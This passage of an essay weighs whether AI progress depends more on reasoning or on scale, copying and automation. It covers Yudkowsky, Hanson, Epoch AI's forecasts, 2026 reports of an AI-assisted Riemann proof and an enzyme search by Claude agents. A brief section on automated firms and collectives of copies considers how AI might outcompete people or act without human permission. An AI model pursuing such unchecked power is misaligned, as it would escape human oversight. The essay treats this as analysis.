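He also set out the main objection. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but humans have language, writing and far larger populations as well as better brains. The more we credit this collective brain, the less we can credit individual brains. Gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge may also be something a species can do only once, in which case AI can't repeat the gain.

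Yudkowsky replied that people may have only just acquired this ability, and that they have to teach every student from the beginning, whereas AIs could copy a skill exactly. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because copying would give AIs scale and better connections, not better reasoning.

In the 2025 interview, Erdil credited culture with most of humans' advantage over other animals, saying that language gives each person much better material to learn from. Patel pointed out that AI systems have never lacked such material, so they might not make a similar jump. He then took back this conclusion, since AIs may one day be able to merge and copy everything they know.

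Yudkowsky also thought that adding more people to a problem helps surprisingly little. His example was a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov took 62 moves to beat a team called The World, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky added in a note that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakened the example. The team also played far better than its best members could have alone, so the game is nearly as good an example of how much adding people can help.

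### A horsepower explosion

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power than before, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and he thought these changes may have been equally important. He expects something similar with AI. He thinks new technology needs supply chains, customers and inventions in other industries as well as good reasoning.

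The comparison is imperfect because a machine that reasons, unlike a steam engine, could help reform a bank or design a better steam engine. The other changes would still be necessary, but they might come sooner. Erdil also thinks reasoning matters. When Patel asked him whether a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann would do more for growth than a million people picked at random, he agreed that they would do much more.

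Erdil and Besiroglu, like Hanson, expect very fast growth eventually. Besiroglu estimated that a $30,000 AI chip performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If it could also do the work of someone who earns $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would soon pay for itself, and the economy might double about once a year. They often speak of 30 percent annual growth, which would double an economy every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3 percent.

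Erdil and Besiroglu differed from many forecasters mainly about when this would start. In 2025 Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. They extrapolated from AI's recent past, in which it had gained roughly one major ability, such as language or abstract reasoning, for every thousandfold increase in training compute. Besiroglu thought AI still lacked several such abilities, but that compute could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At that rate, AI would gain about one more ability before growth in compute had to slow down.

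Anthropic's later figures fit the rule badly, since most of its 2026 models can do far more than GPT-4 with nowhere near a thousand times as much computation. This forecast seems to have been too cautious because belief in scale led to too little weight being given to better methods.

### A fifth of productivity growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) quantify the idea that research gets too much credit. They were responding to the heads of several AI companies, who expected AI to benefit the world mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D).

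They started from official estimates that the productivity of American workers grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and that privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this. Public R&D is smaller but its benefits spread more widely, so they used another study to allow a further 0.2 points for it. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

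If this is right, AI would add more to the economy by doing ordinary work than by doing research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett also thought that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could fully replace researchers. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, including only one of the five most important.

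They were also sceptical that AI could speed up its own development without a lot more computing power. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment at 0.7. If reasoning and experiments had the same elasticity in AI research, and equal weights, unlimited reasoning would raise output only about fivefold. But Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, and manufacturing may be a poor guide.

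A fifth probably underestimates what research contributed. When a company buys a computer, economists count the purchase as equipment, although somebody had to invent the computer first. R&D's share rises to half if we leave equipment out and consider only total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy gets out of its workers and equipment together. Total factor productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year, and R&D contributed 0.4 points of that. But neither figure measures the contribution of reasoning, because R&D budgets pay for plenty of trial and error, and managers who reorganise a factory are reasoning too.

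In a published critique, one critic accepted much of this but expected AI companies to automate their own research early. AI researchers are very well paid, regulators mostly leave their work alone, and the companies understand that work better than any other job. An AI that often makes mistakes could be useful in research long before it was safe for surgery, because one excellent idea makes up for many bad ones. Governments that fear their rivals may also care more about chips and weapons than about total economic output. One reader of the critique argued separately that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to the economy.

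So far the critic seems to have been right about timing. AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, according to both METR's estimate and Tadepalli's lower one. But the company's researchers still have jobs, so we don't yet know whether AI will replace them before it replaces most other people.

### Automated firms and collectives of copies

Patel argued in 2026 that automated firms would beat everyone else through ordinary competition, not because a single AI had outwitted the world. He pointed out that powerful people are rarely the best at abstract reasoning, and that they have power mostly because many others trust them or accept their authority.

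In the 2025 interview he had said that an automated firm could make a thousand copies of its best worker, including everything that worker had learned from experience. A human company with a brilliant engineer has only one, and when the engineer leaves, the company loses much of what they learned on the job. Patel compared this to evolution, which requires variation, selection and accurate copying. Human firms vary, and the market selects among them, but nobody can copy a good one accurately.

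One reader of the 2026 argument replied that it shouldn't reassure anybody, because a single AI is already a collective. It can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies, and AIs can communicate with each other much more easily than with people.

The reply is partly right. An AI could be both a brilliant reasoner and a large organisation, so evidence that organisations beat individuals doesn't show that people are safe from one AI. But a thousand copies of one worker are less useful than a thousand different people, since the copies will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. They could get stuck on one line of research, like the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment. A company of copies would also still need suppliers, customers and permission to build things, unless it was strong enough to do without them. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost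 exactly this in 2008.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that he had never seen a reasoning model produce "a math concept that even seems slightly interesting to a human mathematician". He found this remarkable because the models knew more mathematics than any person. The lack of examples was one of his reasons for thinking that AI was still far from doing research.

Nineteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a very tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that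 on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid. There is no version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

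Erdil's evidence from 2025 is therefore out of date. AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, even if nobody has yet checked whether the proof contains a concept mathematicians would find interesting.

The proof can be credited to reasoning in one sense, since every line follows from earlier ones. But people and machines usually find proofs by trying many approaches and abandoning most of them, and a computer can try a great many. In mathematics, each attempt also consists of reasoning, so it is hard to separate the contribution of reasoning from that of the number of attempts.

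Claude can't have found the Riemann proof by blind search alone. If a proof has 30 steps with ten possible moves at each, there are 10³⁰ sequences to try, more than any computer could get through. A reasoner who can narrow each choice to two leaves about a billion, which a computer can easily search. The Riemann proof is vastly longer than 30 steps, so Claude must have been very good at choosing what to try. It also needed enough computing power to follow up those choices, and a computer that could reliably detect wrong steps.

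Alpöge's judgement counted as well. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported his account of how he and Claude found the proof. He started in a simpler area of mathematics and steered Claude towards one where he thought they might combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considered crucial. To tell how much the proof owed to judgement and how much to search, one would need to know how many approaches Claude tried and what would have happened with less computing power or a different mathematician in charge.

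### How far is mathematics like other fields?

Mathematics is the field where better reasoning should help most, because mathematicians rarely need to wait for an experiment. In 2013 Yudkowsky contrasted it with astronomy and particle physics, where researchers wait for telescopes and accelerators. He wrote that doubling how fast astronomers think might just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence about what AI can work out by reasoning, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it will change medicine or manufacturing.

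Yudkowsky suggested a way to tell whether a field is limited more by thinking or by equipment. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, he argued, their thinking must be scarcer than its equipment, and most laboratories do close at night. But researchers also load samples, clean equipment and watch for faults. An empty laboratory may lack people to do this work rather than people to think, and a better reasoner without a body wouldn't help with that.

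One of his own examples has since weakened his case. He suggested that if AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold has predicted protein structures for years and no such machines have followed, though it is a specialised program trained on laboratory results, not the superintelligence he had in mind.

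A search for new enzymes in September 2026 falls somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. That adds up to nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The agents did no experiments, but their search depended on databases that laboratories had spent decades filling with DNA sequences.

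A dispute over credit soon followed, as CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

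If Anthropic's account is right, this was a simultaneous discovery, and the DNA databases had probably put the finding within reach of anyone who searched hard enough. If Mestre is right about the guidance, some of the credit for the agents' search belongs to the judgement of the people who told them where to look. Either way, many agents did in a day what would have taken one person years. But in early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. To find out, biologists will probably have to make the enzymes and test them in living cells, and adding more agents won't make the cells grow faster.
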